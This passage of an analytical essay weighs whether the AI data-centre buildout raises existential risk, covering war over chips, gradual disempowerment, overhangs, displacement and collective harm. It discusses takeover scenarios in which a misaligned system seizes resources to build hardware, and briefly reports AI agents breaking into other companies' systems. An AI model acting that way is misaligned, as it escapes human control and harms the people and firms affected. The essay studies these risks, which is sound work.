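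The main criticism, made by Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a government can detect a missile launch far more easily than progress in a rival's laboratory. A state might miss a breakthrough and fail to act, or mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow a visible attack, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is still ambiguous, and the target may regard it as unprovoked aggression. The buildout could make the problem worse, because more sites give a rival more to watch, and a project spread over many sites is harder to stop with a limited strike.

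Chip supply could also become a motive for war. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. Greater demand for compute raises the value of those factories, which might tempt a government to seize them or deny them to a rival. Their value might also discourage a war, since the fighting would probably destroy the factories and leave both sides without chips.

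These harms could occur even if governments are wrong about AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that the mere belief that two countries are in an arms race could discourage cooperation, draw money into weapons and make conflict more likely. A state could bomb a data centre to prevent a superintelligence that would never have existed. In mediation theory, holding the AI systems at "none misaligned or misused" would not remove this risk, because the fear would remain. The controlled direct effect of the buildout could therefore be greater than zero.

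However, the strike would endanger humanity only if the conflict escalated, most obviously to nuclear war, so here the buildout is a risk factor that acts through another hazard.

Nobody has a credible estimate of how much the buildout changes the chance of such a war. Ord guesses that great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk over the century. If the buildout raised the chance of great-power war by a twentieth, a figure assumed only for illustration, and the risk rose in proportion, it would add about 0.08 points. This is about a hundred times the crude estimate of data centres' direct climate risk. Even if the buildout raised the chance of war by only a thousandth, the added risk from war would still be larger than the direct climate risk.

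### Systems that do as they are told

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse leaves out a third class, *structural risks*. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's summary, these are cases where AI does harm by changing the conditions under which people and governments act. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples was nuclear stability. A country feels safe from a nuclear attack if it knows that some of its weapons would survive to retaliate. If AI made hidden submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, that confidence would weaken, and a government might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. This could happen even if the detection system worked perfectly and the people who installed it wanted only to defend their country.

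Accidents don't fit neatly under misalignment either. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's summary of the scheme, they include any glitch, fault or oversight that makes a system behave harmfully. A warning system can mistake a meteor for a missile without pursuing an aim of its own, and the error is catastrophic only because it can lead to a nuclear launch.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen extend the structural argument to power inside and between societies, worrying about states that use AI to watch their citizens and technology companies too powerful for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides settled, and the dispute posed no existential risk, but a country that depended on a few companies' data centres for its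 administration, defence and scientific research would have much more to lose in a similar one.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how harms of this size might add up to a catastrophe. In the usual story, which she calls *decisive*, a superintelligent system does something sudden and overwhelming. On her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust over many years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She lists disinformation, surveillance, discrimination, job losses and the energy consumed in training AI among the contributing harms. She also lists malicious use, so the accumulative route can involve misuse but doesn't depend on it.

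The hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh says that setting a critical threshold would require drawing on risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, and she leaves the evaluation of thresholds to other work. Without a threshold, an observer can't tell a society approaching collapse from one coping with ordinary troubles. Societies also repair themselves, as they did after printing, industrialisation and broadcasting disrupted established institutions, although none of these could replace human judgement across most of the economy.

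*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, starts from that possibility and gives the most developed account of how people might lose control without any AI system rebelling. Its premise is that economies and governments serve human needs partly because they need humans. Employers need workers, who can strike. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems could do this work better and more cheaply, those incentives would fade.

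Competition would drive the change. A company that kept people in charge of decisions would lose ground to one that did not, and a government might fear falling behind in the same way. Economic and political changes would then reinforce each other. Companies that no longer relied on human labour could lobby for laws that suited them, and a state that drew its revenue from AI would have less reason to listen to voters who objected. Eventually, people might be unable to recover their influence even if they all wanted to. This could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, and people could die if the economy stopped supplying what they need to live.

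Every AI worker needs chips, so scarce compute would keep people's labour valuable for longer, while a rapid buildout would make replacing them cheaper and leave less time to adapt. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people would let it happen. They would still own property and have votes for some time, and could use both to tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. Oil states are a partial comparison. Many political scientists think governments that live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them, but Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. However, Norway had strong institutions before it found the oil, and whether today's institutions are strong enough for a much larger change is a matter of judgement.

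### The dispute over the word "misalignment"

A defender of the "only" claim can reply that gradual disempowerment is itself a form of misalignment. If AI systems served their users' interests, they would notice that people were losing control, warn them and help them organise. On this view, a system that helps its owner make a slightly larger profit while the owner's whole society becomes irrelevant has misunderstood what the owner wants. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, gives this reply some support by describing the economy, culture and the state as systems that can become misaligned with human interests.

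They argue that aligning each AI system with its user would not align society as a whole. In an example with invented figures, 100 firms each consider handing their management to AI. A firm that does so gains £1 million and causes £2 million of harm, which all 100 firms share equally. Its own share of the harm is £20,000, so an honest AI adviser would tell the owner to go ahead. If every firm follows this advice, each gains £1 million but suffers £2 million of harm, leaving it £1 million worse off. This happens even though no adviser deceived its client or pursued its own aims, and no client meant any harm.

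Better advisers might propose an agreement among the firms, which is a reason for hope. But an agreement needs enforcement, and some firms might gain more by refusing it. People also fail to solve such problems with honest human advisers, as slow progress on climate change shows.

The dispute is partly about the definition of misalignment. If misalignment requires aims that nobody intended, the advisers in the example are aligned, and gradual disempowerment is a counterexample to the "only" claim. AI could instead be called misaligned whenever it leads to an outcome that humanity as a whole would reject. The claim would then be true, but only because the definition would cover almost any AI catastrophe except deliberate misuse. The narrower definition is more useful for policy. Developers can test a single system for deception or disobedience before release, but those tests would not show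 what happens when a million obedient systems compete.

### When the AI system builds the hardware

A dangerous AI system could itself drive a compute buildout, whereas in most accounts of AI risk people build the data centres first and the dangerous system then appears inside them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* recounts a thought experiment attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An advanced system has the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It might take over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers, leaving none for people. It would do this without any ill will towards them, because computing power is useful for almost any goal.

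Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a physical version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their scenario, a misaligned superintelligence keeps building power stations, factories and computers for its own purposes, and the practical limit on this growth is how fast the planet can radiate the machinery's heat into space. The Earth would become too hot for people long before growth reached that limit, so humanity would die of something very like an environmental effect of data centres.

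Companies plan nothing close to this. Data centres are forecast to use 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts, or about 0.0002 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.7 watts per square metre. Data centres would have to use about 16,000 times the forecast amount of electricity before their waste heat alone had a comparable effect.

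A 16,000-fold increase is only about 14 doublings, though, which would take 70 years if consumption doubled every five years. Physics alone therefore doesn't rule the outcome out. No forecaster expects growth to continue at that rate for so long, and a society in control of its own construction would have every reason to stop long before then. The outcome is far-fetched because we assume that people, or systems that serve them, would still be deciding what to build. That assumption fails in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, where a misaligned system is in charge. It could also fail if the economy slipped from human control in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

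In the misaligned version, misalignment leads to the hardware expansion, and the hardware directly causes extinction. This is consistent with the "only" claim, because the expansion would not happen without the misaligned system. It does refute the looser claim that the machines' physical effects could never be what kills people. The data centres that companies are building now would train and run the first dangerous system, and the deaths would be caused by data centres built later.

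### AI systems that could suffer

If some AI systems can suffer, now or in the future, the buildout could do great harm even if every system is obedient and no user means any harm. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) that conscious machines might suffer and that people could copy them in vast numbers, so he called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating them. The amount of suffering would depend on compute, since twice as many chips could run twice as many copies. The argument depends on whether any computer program can be conscious, which philosophers and neuroscientists dispute, and on whether anyone could tell if one were.

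Humanity could flourish while its machines suffered, so this concern is separate from extinction. An existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and even enormous suffering would not by itself meet that definition. The suffering could become an existential catastrophe if people built a civilisation that depended on suffering minds and could no longer change course, because such a future might be worth little even if humans prospered.

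The possible suffering of AI systems would be more central to existential risk under a wider definition. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the modern idea of existential risk, wrote of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life". Kasirzadeh reads his definition as including all sentient beings, but deliberately limits her own work to humanity. A system might be sentient without being intelligent, so even Bostrom's wording would cover a suffering AI system only if it was also intelligent.

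### Whether "only" survives

| Route | Needs a misaligned or misused system? | Could it be existential? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions and air pollution | No | Not on any published projection | About a hundredth of a degree of warming by 2100, and local deaths |
| Strikes on data centres during a war | No | Not by themselves | Outages so far |
| Sabotage, or war over AI or chips | No, since fear of one is enough | Through escalation, for example to nuclear war | No estimate, but plausibly much larger than emissions |
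| Gradual or accumulative loss of control | Not on the narrow definition | Yes, if people could never regain control | No estimate, and disputed |
| An AI system's own expansion of hardware | Yes, in the standard scenario | Yes | Part of the risk from misalignment |
| Suffering AI systems | No | Only if permanent, and not as extinction | Unknown |

Data centres could do existential harm without any misaligned or misused AI system, so the strict claim that they can do it only through such systems is false. For example, an attack on a data centre could lead a frightened government into nuclear war, even if no AI system had disobeyed its developers or been misused. Gradual disempowerment is a second exception. It is less clearly possible, but harder to dismiss as marginal because obedient AI systems would be central to it.

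There is good support for the weaker claim that the physical effects of the planned data centres could not plausibly cause an existential catastrophe by themselves. The emissions figures would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for this claim to fail. Every other route in the table also requires nuclear weapons, a misaligned system or a society that has handed its decisions to machines. The planned data centres are therefore not a direct existential risk, even though the strict "only" claim fails.

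Another weaker claim is that *most* of the existential risk from data centres comes from misaligned or misused systems. Many researchers would accept this, but the evidence is inconclusive. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord explains his one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI as a 50 per cent chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that humanity is then no longer in charge of its future. That estimate could include both control that people gave up gradually and control that a rebellious system seized. Until someone estimates the two separately, "most" is a judgement about how societies would cope with obedient AI, which we can't learn from research on misaligned systems.

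## Whether building less would lower the total risk

A freeze on data centres would limit the compute available to dangerous AI systems, but companies might build abroad instead, or install several years' worth of chips at once when the freeze ended. Safety researchers would also have fewer chips. The buildout is a risk factor only if building less would lower the total risk after accounting for all these effects.

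### The break-even point

In the invented example of fast and slow construction, the risk of catastrophe was c × q + d, where c is the chance of dangerously capable AI, q the chance that it then goes catastrophically wrong, and d the risk by other routes. With q at 0.1, the risk was 5.1 per cent under fast construction and 3.05 per cent under slow. To see how bad the side effects of slow construction would have to be, keep its other figures, let q vary, and set its risk equal to the risk under fast construction:

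0.3 × q + 0.0005 = 0.051

q = 0.0505 / 0.3 ≈ 0.168

Slow construction would therefore increase the total risk if it raised q from 0.10 to more than about 0.168. Dangerously capable AI would be less likely to appear, but each such system would be about two thirds more likely to cause a disaster. This could happen if capabilities jumped after a pause, if safety researchers ran short of chips, or if a careless developer overtook a careful one.

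The example favours slow construction in one respect. A freeze would probably delay dangerous capabilities rather than prevent them, so the gap between a c of 0.3 and a c of 0.5 would be temporary. Over a century, c might be 0.9 at either speed. Apart from the small effect on d, slow construction would then help only by lowering q. If the extra time lowered q from 0.10 to 0.08, the risk would fall by 1.8 percentage points. If q rose to 0.12 instead, the risk would rise by the same amount.

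### What a year's delay is worth

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that about 50 years of alignment research would reduce that chance to nearly zero. If progress were steady, each year of delay would then remove about one percentage point of risk.

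Delay also carries risk, because an aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers. McAleese uses Ord's estimates to compare this risk with the benefit of more time for alignment research. Dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids together add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk for each year humanity stays exposed to them, a three-hundredth of what a year of alignment research might remove. New technologies add much more risk. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, some of them unforeseen, total about 8 per cent over the century, close to his 10 per cent for AI.

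Those 8 points are the main reason to hurry. If an aligned superintelligence arrived before the other technologies matured, humanity might have to survive one dangerous transition instead of several. McAleese objects that hurrying would leave less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. He would rather slow every dangerous technology and speed up the protective ones, though he admits that the coordination this requires may be hard to achieve.

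Spread evenly over a century, 8 per cent is 0.08 percentage points a year, so on these figures a year of delay would remove about twelve times as much risk as it added. That advantage could easily disappear. If a year of alignment research removed a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, the risk added and the risk removed would almost balance. They would also almost balance if all the danger from new technologies fell within one decade, because each year of delay during that decade would add 0.8 points.

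McAleese made his one-point guess before ChatGPT appeared, and he calls it very uncertain. The guess is also for a one-year delay in the arrival of superintelligence, whereas a one-year freeze on construction might delay dangerous systems by only a few months, because developers would still have their existing chips and could still improve their algorithms.

The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. McAleese expects alignment research to become more useful as the systems that researchers can study become more like the dangerous ones. A month gained shortly before a breakthrough could therefore be more valuable than a month gained now. A policy that gained time now but led to faster progress later might do more harm than good.

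### Overhangs

An *overhang* is unused room for a sudden jump in capability. Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chipmakers kept improving their chips. When the ban ended, developers could train on far more compute than before and might quickly make up the five years of lost progress. Researchers would then have little time to study each new system before the next one replaced it.

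Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this idea in February 2023 to argue for moving quickly. In his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that a slower takeoff, meaning slower progress after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be easier to make safe. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman thought that reaching AGI soon would help keep the takeoff slow, because there would be less spare compute for improving the first system. He also suggested that leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the compute for new models.

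OpenAI has since tried to make compute abundant. A year after the essay, Altman was in talks with investors about a plan to expand chip production that could cost $7 trillion. Fortune (2024), citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, put that sum at 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. OpenAI's later projects are smaller, but one of them, a one-gigawatt Stargate campus in Michigan, will cost more than $45 billion, according to investingLive's *Sam Altman* (2026).

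These plans are hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument for reaching AGI while compute was scarce. OpenAI could reply that it uses new chips as soon as they arrive, so no idle stock builds up. But even with every chip in use, a company that developed a system good at AI research could move chips from its paying customers to that system, and the more chips it had, the bigger the resulting jump in capability might be. According to The Decoder, OpenAI now expects AGI to arrive through steady improvements instead of one dramatic breakthrough. Steady improvement would make a sudden jump less likely, unless a long pause interrupted it.

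The overhang argument applies most clearly to restrictions on *using* compute. If companies stop training but keep buying chips, unused capacity grows, as it briefly did during the pauses at OpenAI. Freezing construction while still allowing training has roughly the opposite effect, because developers keep using their existing chips and few new ones come into service. Someone worried about overhangs therefore has a reason to prefer limits on hardware to limits on training.

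A construction freeze could still create its own overhang. Chip designs and algorithms would keep improving, and companies might stockpile chips or prepare sites for when the freeze ended. The size of the jump that followed would depend on how much they had stockpiled and prepared, and on whether the freeze ended all at once.

There is little historical evidence for expecting a jump. Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found no good example of an overhang. He was looking for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and progress then grew rapidly back to the trend because an important input had improved in the meantime.

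The closest match to a pause followed by a catch-up was the land speed record. It barely moved between 1939 and 1963, once the Second World War had diverted industry to other purposes. Engineers kept developing engines during the war, including jet engines for aircraft, and after a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, speeds rose extremely fast for two years. Even then, the record did not quite return to its old trend. Fibre-optic cable performance did stall and then catch up, but it stalled for a technical reason, which was that the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once.

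Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. The Moratorium Act would work similarly, because the freeze could end only after Congress passed new AI laws. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may be slow to return. Because AI developers buy so many of the world's AI chips, stopping them would also reduce the money available for improving chips.

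This evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. Most technologies have never gone through an outside interruption while their main input kept improving, so their histories cannot show what happens after one. Heninger found only one case in which growth sped up after such an interruption, and he does not count how many cases could have shown this. He concludes, with suitable modesty, that an overhang is plausible and would be bad but should not be the default expectation.

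McAleese describes another danger of abundant hardware. As powerful chips become cheaper, more groups can afford to build a dangerous system, including small groups that have no safety staff and that inspectors might never notice. Well-funded companies could stay ahead of them by buying hardware faster, but that would bring superintelligence sooner. He suggests that slower hardware progress might be better, since the first developers would be few, visible and have more time. A freeze on data centres would not stop chipmakers from designing better chips, though it would cut the sales that pay for that work.

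### Compute for safety research and defence

Compute can also be a security factor. Altman claims in his essay that OpenAI's best safety work came from studying its most capable models, and argues that developers often have to improve safety and capability together. Experiments on how large models deceive their overseers require large models, and the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in 2026 also needs compute.

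Defence outside the laboratories may need even more compute. A software company that wants to find every serious flaw in its code has to search all of it, while an attacker needs only one flaw, so a shortage of chips could hurt defenders more than attackers. Abundant compute would help attackers too, and the balance probably differs between fields. For example, software companies can send out a repair within hours of finding a flaw, but vaccines take longer to distribute.

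The best reply is that safety research needs a larger share of compute more than it needs a larger total. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 5 for safety. If it doubles its compute and keeps the same proportions, it uses 10 units for safety and 190 for everything else. If it instead moves 5 existing units to safety and buys nothing, it also uses 10 for safety, but only 90 for everything else. The essay itself calls for a higher ratio of safety progress to capability progress, and doubling everything leaves the ratio of safety compute to other compute unchanged.

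Competition makes it hard to move those 5 units, because companies could use them to serve customers or train the next product. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, and in May 2024 it disbanded the team it had set up for that research. A rule reserving a share of chips for safety could help more than new buildings, with or without a construction freeze. Getting better evidence would require companies to publish how much compute they use for safety research and what that research achieves.

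### A lead over less careful rivals

When OpenAI announced Stargate, Altman and President Trump presented it as a way to secure America's lead over China in AI (Fortune, 2025). Their case was largely about jobs and economic growth, but a lead could also affect existential risk. A developer that is well ahead can pause to test a worrying system without being overtaken. Who builds superintelligence first may also matter a great deal. McAleese thinks an aligned superintelligence could probably prevent a later, misaligned one from doing harm.

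More invented figures give an idea of how much the lead would have to change. Suppose q is 0.05 if a careful developer gets there first and 0.30 if a careless one does. With a 20 per cent chance that the careless developer wins, the average is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

which is the value in the original example. For slow construction to push the average above 0.168, the careless developer's chance of winning would have to rise from 20 to more than 47 per cent. That is a large change, but not an absurd one if a country that led by a few months stopped building for several years.

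A lead reduces risk only if the leader uses it to be careful. In the bill's findings, published by the US Senate, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic sets a similar condition about other countries. If leaders will slow down only when everyone else does, having a lead makes them little more careful. Anthropic did later delay training on its own, so the condition is not absolute.

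Catching up is also cheaper than leading, so fast construction by the leader may speed up the careless rival too. The rival's government may respond by building faster, which would leave both sides less time for tests. The argument also assumes that the leader is the more careful developer. American laboratories publish a good deal of safety research, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

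A national freeze would barely change the ranking of American companies, since each would keep the chips it already had. How it affected any lead would depend mainly on what happened abroad.

### Construction that moves elsewhere

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said on the day Sanders announced his bill that a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker", NOTUS reported. Taken literally, this is a claim about *displacement*, in which construction stopped in one place goes ahead in another. China would build faster only if the moratorium released something it could use, such as chips, engineers or investment. If China kept building at the same speed while the United States stopped, it would narrow the gap or take the lead, which might also be dangerous but would not be displacement.

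The Moratorium Act's ban on exporting hardware to countries without comparable AI laws is a partial answer. It covers networking and storage equipment as well as chips, and it applies to re-exports between foreign countries as well as direct sales. Hardly any country could qualify at first, since even the United States would not yet have the required laws, so American companies could not simply ship their spare chips to a country with looser rules.

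The ban is a reasonable answer to the fear that an American freeze would supply China's buildout, but it could not stop China from making its own chips and catching up that way. Its effect would also depend on whether American rules covered chips shipped directly from Taiwan's factories to other countries, which the bill does not specify.

Developers can avoid a construction freeze without leaving the state, as Texas showed in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the state's main grid, and described the result as a pause on all new ones. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs that grid, said it could stop only connections of at least 75 megawatts (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). The pause left out smaller projects and those with their own power plants.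 It also left out places the main grid does not serve, such as El Paso (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

Many developers already planned to do without the grid because the wait for a connection had grown to years. Grist's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* describes a planned AI complex near New Braunfels with a private 1,200-megawatt gas plant, enough to power a major city. A pause that stopped only grid connections gave developers another reason to generate their own electricity.

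On 21 September Abbott closed much of this gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centre projects. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) notes that the order affected sites with their own generators that did not yet have air permits. Some construction permits were still issued until campaign groups noticed, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

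FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, including one to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. The grid pause seems to have lasted longer, since National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that it had ended. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium.

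The episode is better evidence of how displacement can happen than of how much of it there is. A few months is too short for many companies to buy land and start again in another state. Many of the projects that Texas paused would also probably never have been built. More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect, with a potential demand of 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. In September ERCOT conditionally placed only 204 of them, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier, and it left 373 others out of its first planning study. To measure displacement, a researcher would have to follow individual projects and see which of them reappeared elsewhere.

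How much construction moves also depends on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, a company that loses a site can sell its chips or install them somewhere else, and the world's supply of compute hardly changes. If sites and electricity are scarce, some chips will stay in storage. The head of commercial operations at IREN, a developer with projects in West Texas, told Grist that data centre capacity and power were both in short supply. He has an obvious interest in reporting a shortage, but his account suggests that blocked sites were a loss to the industry.

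The invented example shows how displacement would narrow the margin for error. In this table, c and d move back towards their fast-construction values in proportion to how much construction goes ahead elsewhere.

| Share of stopped construction that moves | c | Total risk if q stays at 0.10 | Value of q at which the freeze stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3.05% | 0.168 |
| Half | 0.40 | 4.08% | 0.126 |
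| All | 0.50 | 5.10% | 0.100 |

If half the construction moves elsewhere, the freeze lowers the risk by about one percentage point instead of two, and a rise in q from 0.10 to 0.126 would cancel that reduction. If all of it moves, the freeze has no benefit, and any rise in q increases the total risk. Such a rise is quite possible, because the new owners might be less careful or less open to inspection. The effect of a freeze therefore depends on which countries or states receive the construction, as well as how much of it moves.

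### One data centre among hundreds

A company that wants to build a single site can argue that the site makes no difference to human survival, because hundreds of others are going ahead and no AI catastrophe will depend on this one. But if that is true of every site, it is hard to see how the whole buildout could add any risk.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. Each can truthfully say that no victim would notice if he stopped. Parfit thought each still acts wrongly, because an act that makes no noticeable difference by itself can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm.

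Shelly Kagan offered a different solution in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the number of chickens that farmers raise, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who does not know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. Kagan argued that all such cases must contain triggers, even Parfit's, because if no single press of a button made a difference to the pain, a thousand presses could not make one either.

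Julia Nefsky replied the same year, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, that Kagan had not shown this. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Pain may likewise increase without any particular step at which the victim starts to feel worse. If there is no trigger, nobody has a chance of setting it off, so Kagan's calculation cannot be applied.

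Nefsky's objection has less force against data centres because the harm is a probability of catastrophe, which can rise by an amount too small for anyone to feel. Some thresholds are also fairly sharp. One more site could determine whether there are enough chips to complete a training run of a given size in the available time. Although "dangerously capable" is a vague description, the chance of catastrophe could rise gradually across the borderline cases.

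If 400 equal sites accounted for the 2.05 percentage points of added risk in the invented example, and nobody knew which of them would prove decisive, each would add about 0.005 points on average, or 1 in 20,000. For a population of eight billion, that is an expected loss of about 400,000 lives per site. This figure is as uncertain as the example, but it shows that a small share of an extremely large harm can still be large.

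Real sites differ in size. A one-gigawatt campus like the one in Michigan would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly, or about 2 per cent of the growth in AI sites' electricity use that the International Energy Agency expects between 2025 and 2030. If the 2.05 points came from that growth and rose in proportion to electricity use, the campus would account for nearly 0.05 points and a 20-megawatt site for about 0.001.

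Even the average can mislead, because companies keep some capacity in reserve and can rent more. A developer that loses one site may still have enough chips for its next training run, so the chance that a particular site is decisive could be well below 1 in 400. The chance would be higher for a site designed for one very large run.

Displacement is also likely to be greater for one site than for a whole country. If a county turns a developer away, the developer can apply to the next county and take its chips and customers there. If nine tenths of the blocked capacity went ahead elsewhere, stopping an average site would remove about 0.0005 points in the example instead of 0.005. A county board can therefore expect its refusal to achieve much less than a national law would, unless the refusal encouraged other counties to follow. A company planning fifty sites can't use the small effect of each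 site as an excuse, because it decides on all fifty and is responsible for their combined effect.

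## Which causal claims a critic may reject

A slogan such as "data centres threaten human existence" can express at least six causal claims, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another. In the table, "the buildout" means the construction that companies plan worldwide, and "here" means in a single country, state or county.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
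| A. Data centres are themselves a direct existential risk. | A credible account of how their physical effects could end civilisation without dangerous AI, nuclear weapons or any other hazard | Measurements showing that those effects are far too small |
| B. The buildout will lead to extinction. | Evidence that extinction is nearly certain if construction goes ahead | A realistic chance that humanity survives |
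| C. AI could not cause extinction without the buildout. | Proof that existing chips could never support a lethal system, however good algorithms become | One plausible route to extinction on existing chips |
| D. Under present safety conditions, the buildout raises the probability of existential catastrophe. | Evidence that extra compute adds to the danger, and that its protective effects are smaller | Evidence that extra compute adds nothing to the danger, or that its protective effects are at least as large |
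| E. This particular site raises that probability appreciably. | Evidence that the site would supply compute its users could not get elsewhere, and that this compute matters | Evidence that they would build or rent the same capacity elsewhere |
| F. A halt here would lower that probability. | Evidence that the risk would fall once companies, rivals and governments had responded | Evidence that construction would simply move, or that the halt would create at least as much danger as it removed |

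A critic has good reason to reject A, B and C. A would be plausible only if forecasts of data centres' emissions were wrong by several orders of magnitude. B requires near-certainty, and even Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes extinction leaves at least an 80 per cent chance that it does not. Nobody can show that C is true, because companies would keep using their existing chips, and developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability.

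D is the claim that the buildout is a risk factor. "Under present safety conditions" is better read as a starting point from which safety can improve or decline than as an assumption that today's safety methods, laws and security stay as they are while compute grows. Extra compute might support better safety research, and slower construction might leave more time for it. A legislator needs to take both effects into account.

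The word "appreciably" in E needs a threshold. For a population of eight billion, an added risk of one in a million is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, even though the probability sounds negligible. Without an agreed threshold, people may argue about E even when they agree on all the facts.

### What follows from what

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of extinction over the next century is 5 per cent if companies build as planned and 3 per cent if they build nothing more, and that all of this risk comes from misaligned or misused AI. Data centres would be harmless without dangerous AI, so A is false. Humanity would probably survive the buildout, so B is false. AI could cause extinction on existing chips, so C is false. But the buildout adds two percentage points of risk, so D is true.

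Refuting A, B and C together therefore does not refute D. Similarly, smoking makes lung cancer much more likely, even though many smokers never develop it and some people who have never smoked do.

Proving B would not settle D either. If "will lead to extinction" is only a forecast, extinction could be nearly certain with the buildout and just as certain without it, if a lethal system would eventually run on existing chips. C supports D more strongly. If AI could cause extinction only with the buildout, and might well do so with it, the buildout raises the risk from AI. It could still lower the total risk if the extra compute prevented enough catastrophes of other kinds.

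D does not imply E, because the whole buildout adds the two percentage points, and a developer that loses one site may find the same capacity elsewhere. D does not imply F either. If one country stopped construction and all of it moved abroad, the risk would stay at 5 per cent, and it could rise if a less careful developer took the lead.

F could be true even if D is false. In a speech the evening before he introduced the Moratorium Act, Sanders said that a halt would give the country time to work out how to make AI safe, according to Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026). If companies accepted strict safety laws so they could start building again, the halt might lower the risk even if extra chips did not affect that risk. A critic who refuted D would still have to answer this argument.

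The statement "Data centres do not kill people" is probably false if taken literally, because power stations that supply data centres pollute the air. As a statement about human extinction, it is a good answer to A but not to the other claims, which allow that something other than data centres does the killing.

Showing that AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe at all would be far more damaging. The buildout could not then add to the danger from AI, because there would be none. C would be true, but only because AI could not cause extinction even with the buildout. D would lose its main support but not all of it, since governments that wrongly feared a rival's AI could still go to war over it. Saying only that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely is a weaker objection. It makes the buildout's contribution smaller but not zero, because a factor matters less when the risk it acts on is small.

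### Critics who doubt the danger from AI

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely" but "not an impossibility". It was written after leading researchers signed a May 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The essay argues that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the climate or habitat, and that none of these applies to AI. It reasons that people supply AI's electricity, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive until machines could do everything from mining metals to making chips. Each step towards that point would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. The essay counts the growth of AI infrastructure as one of these checkpoints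 because data centers need people to build them.

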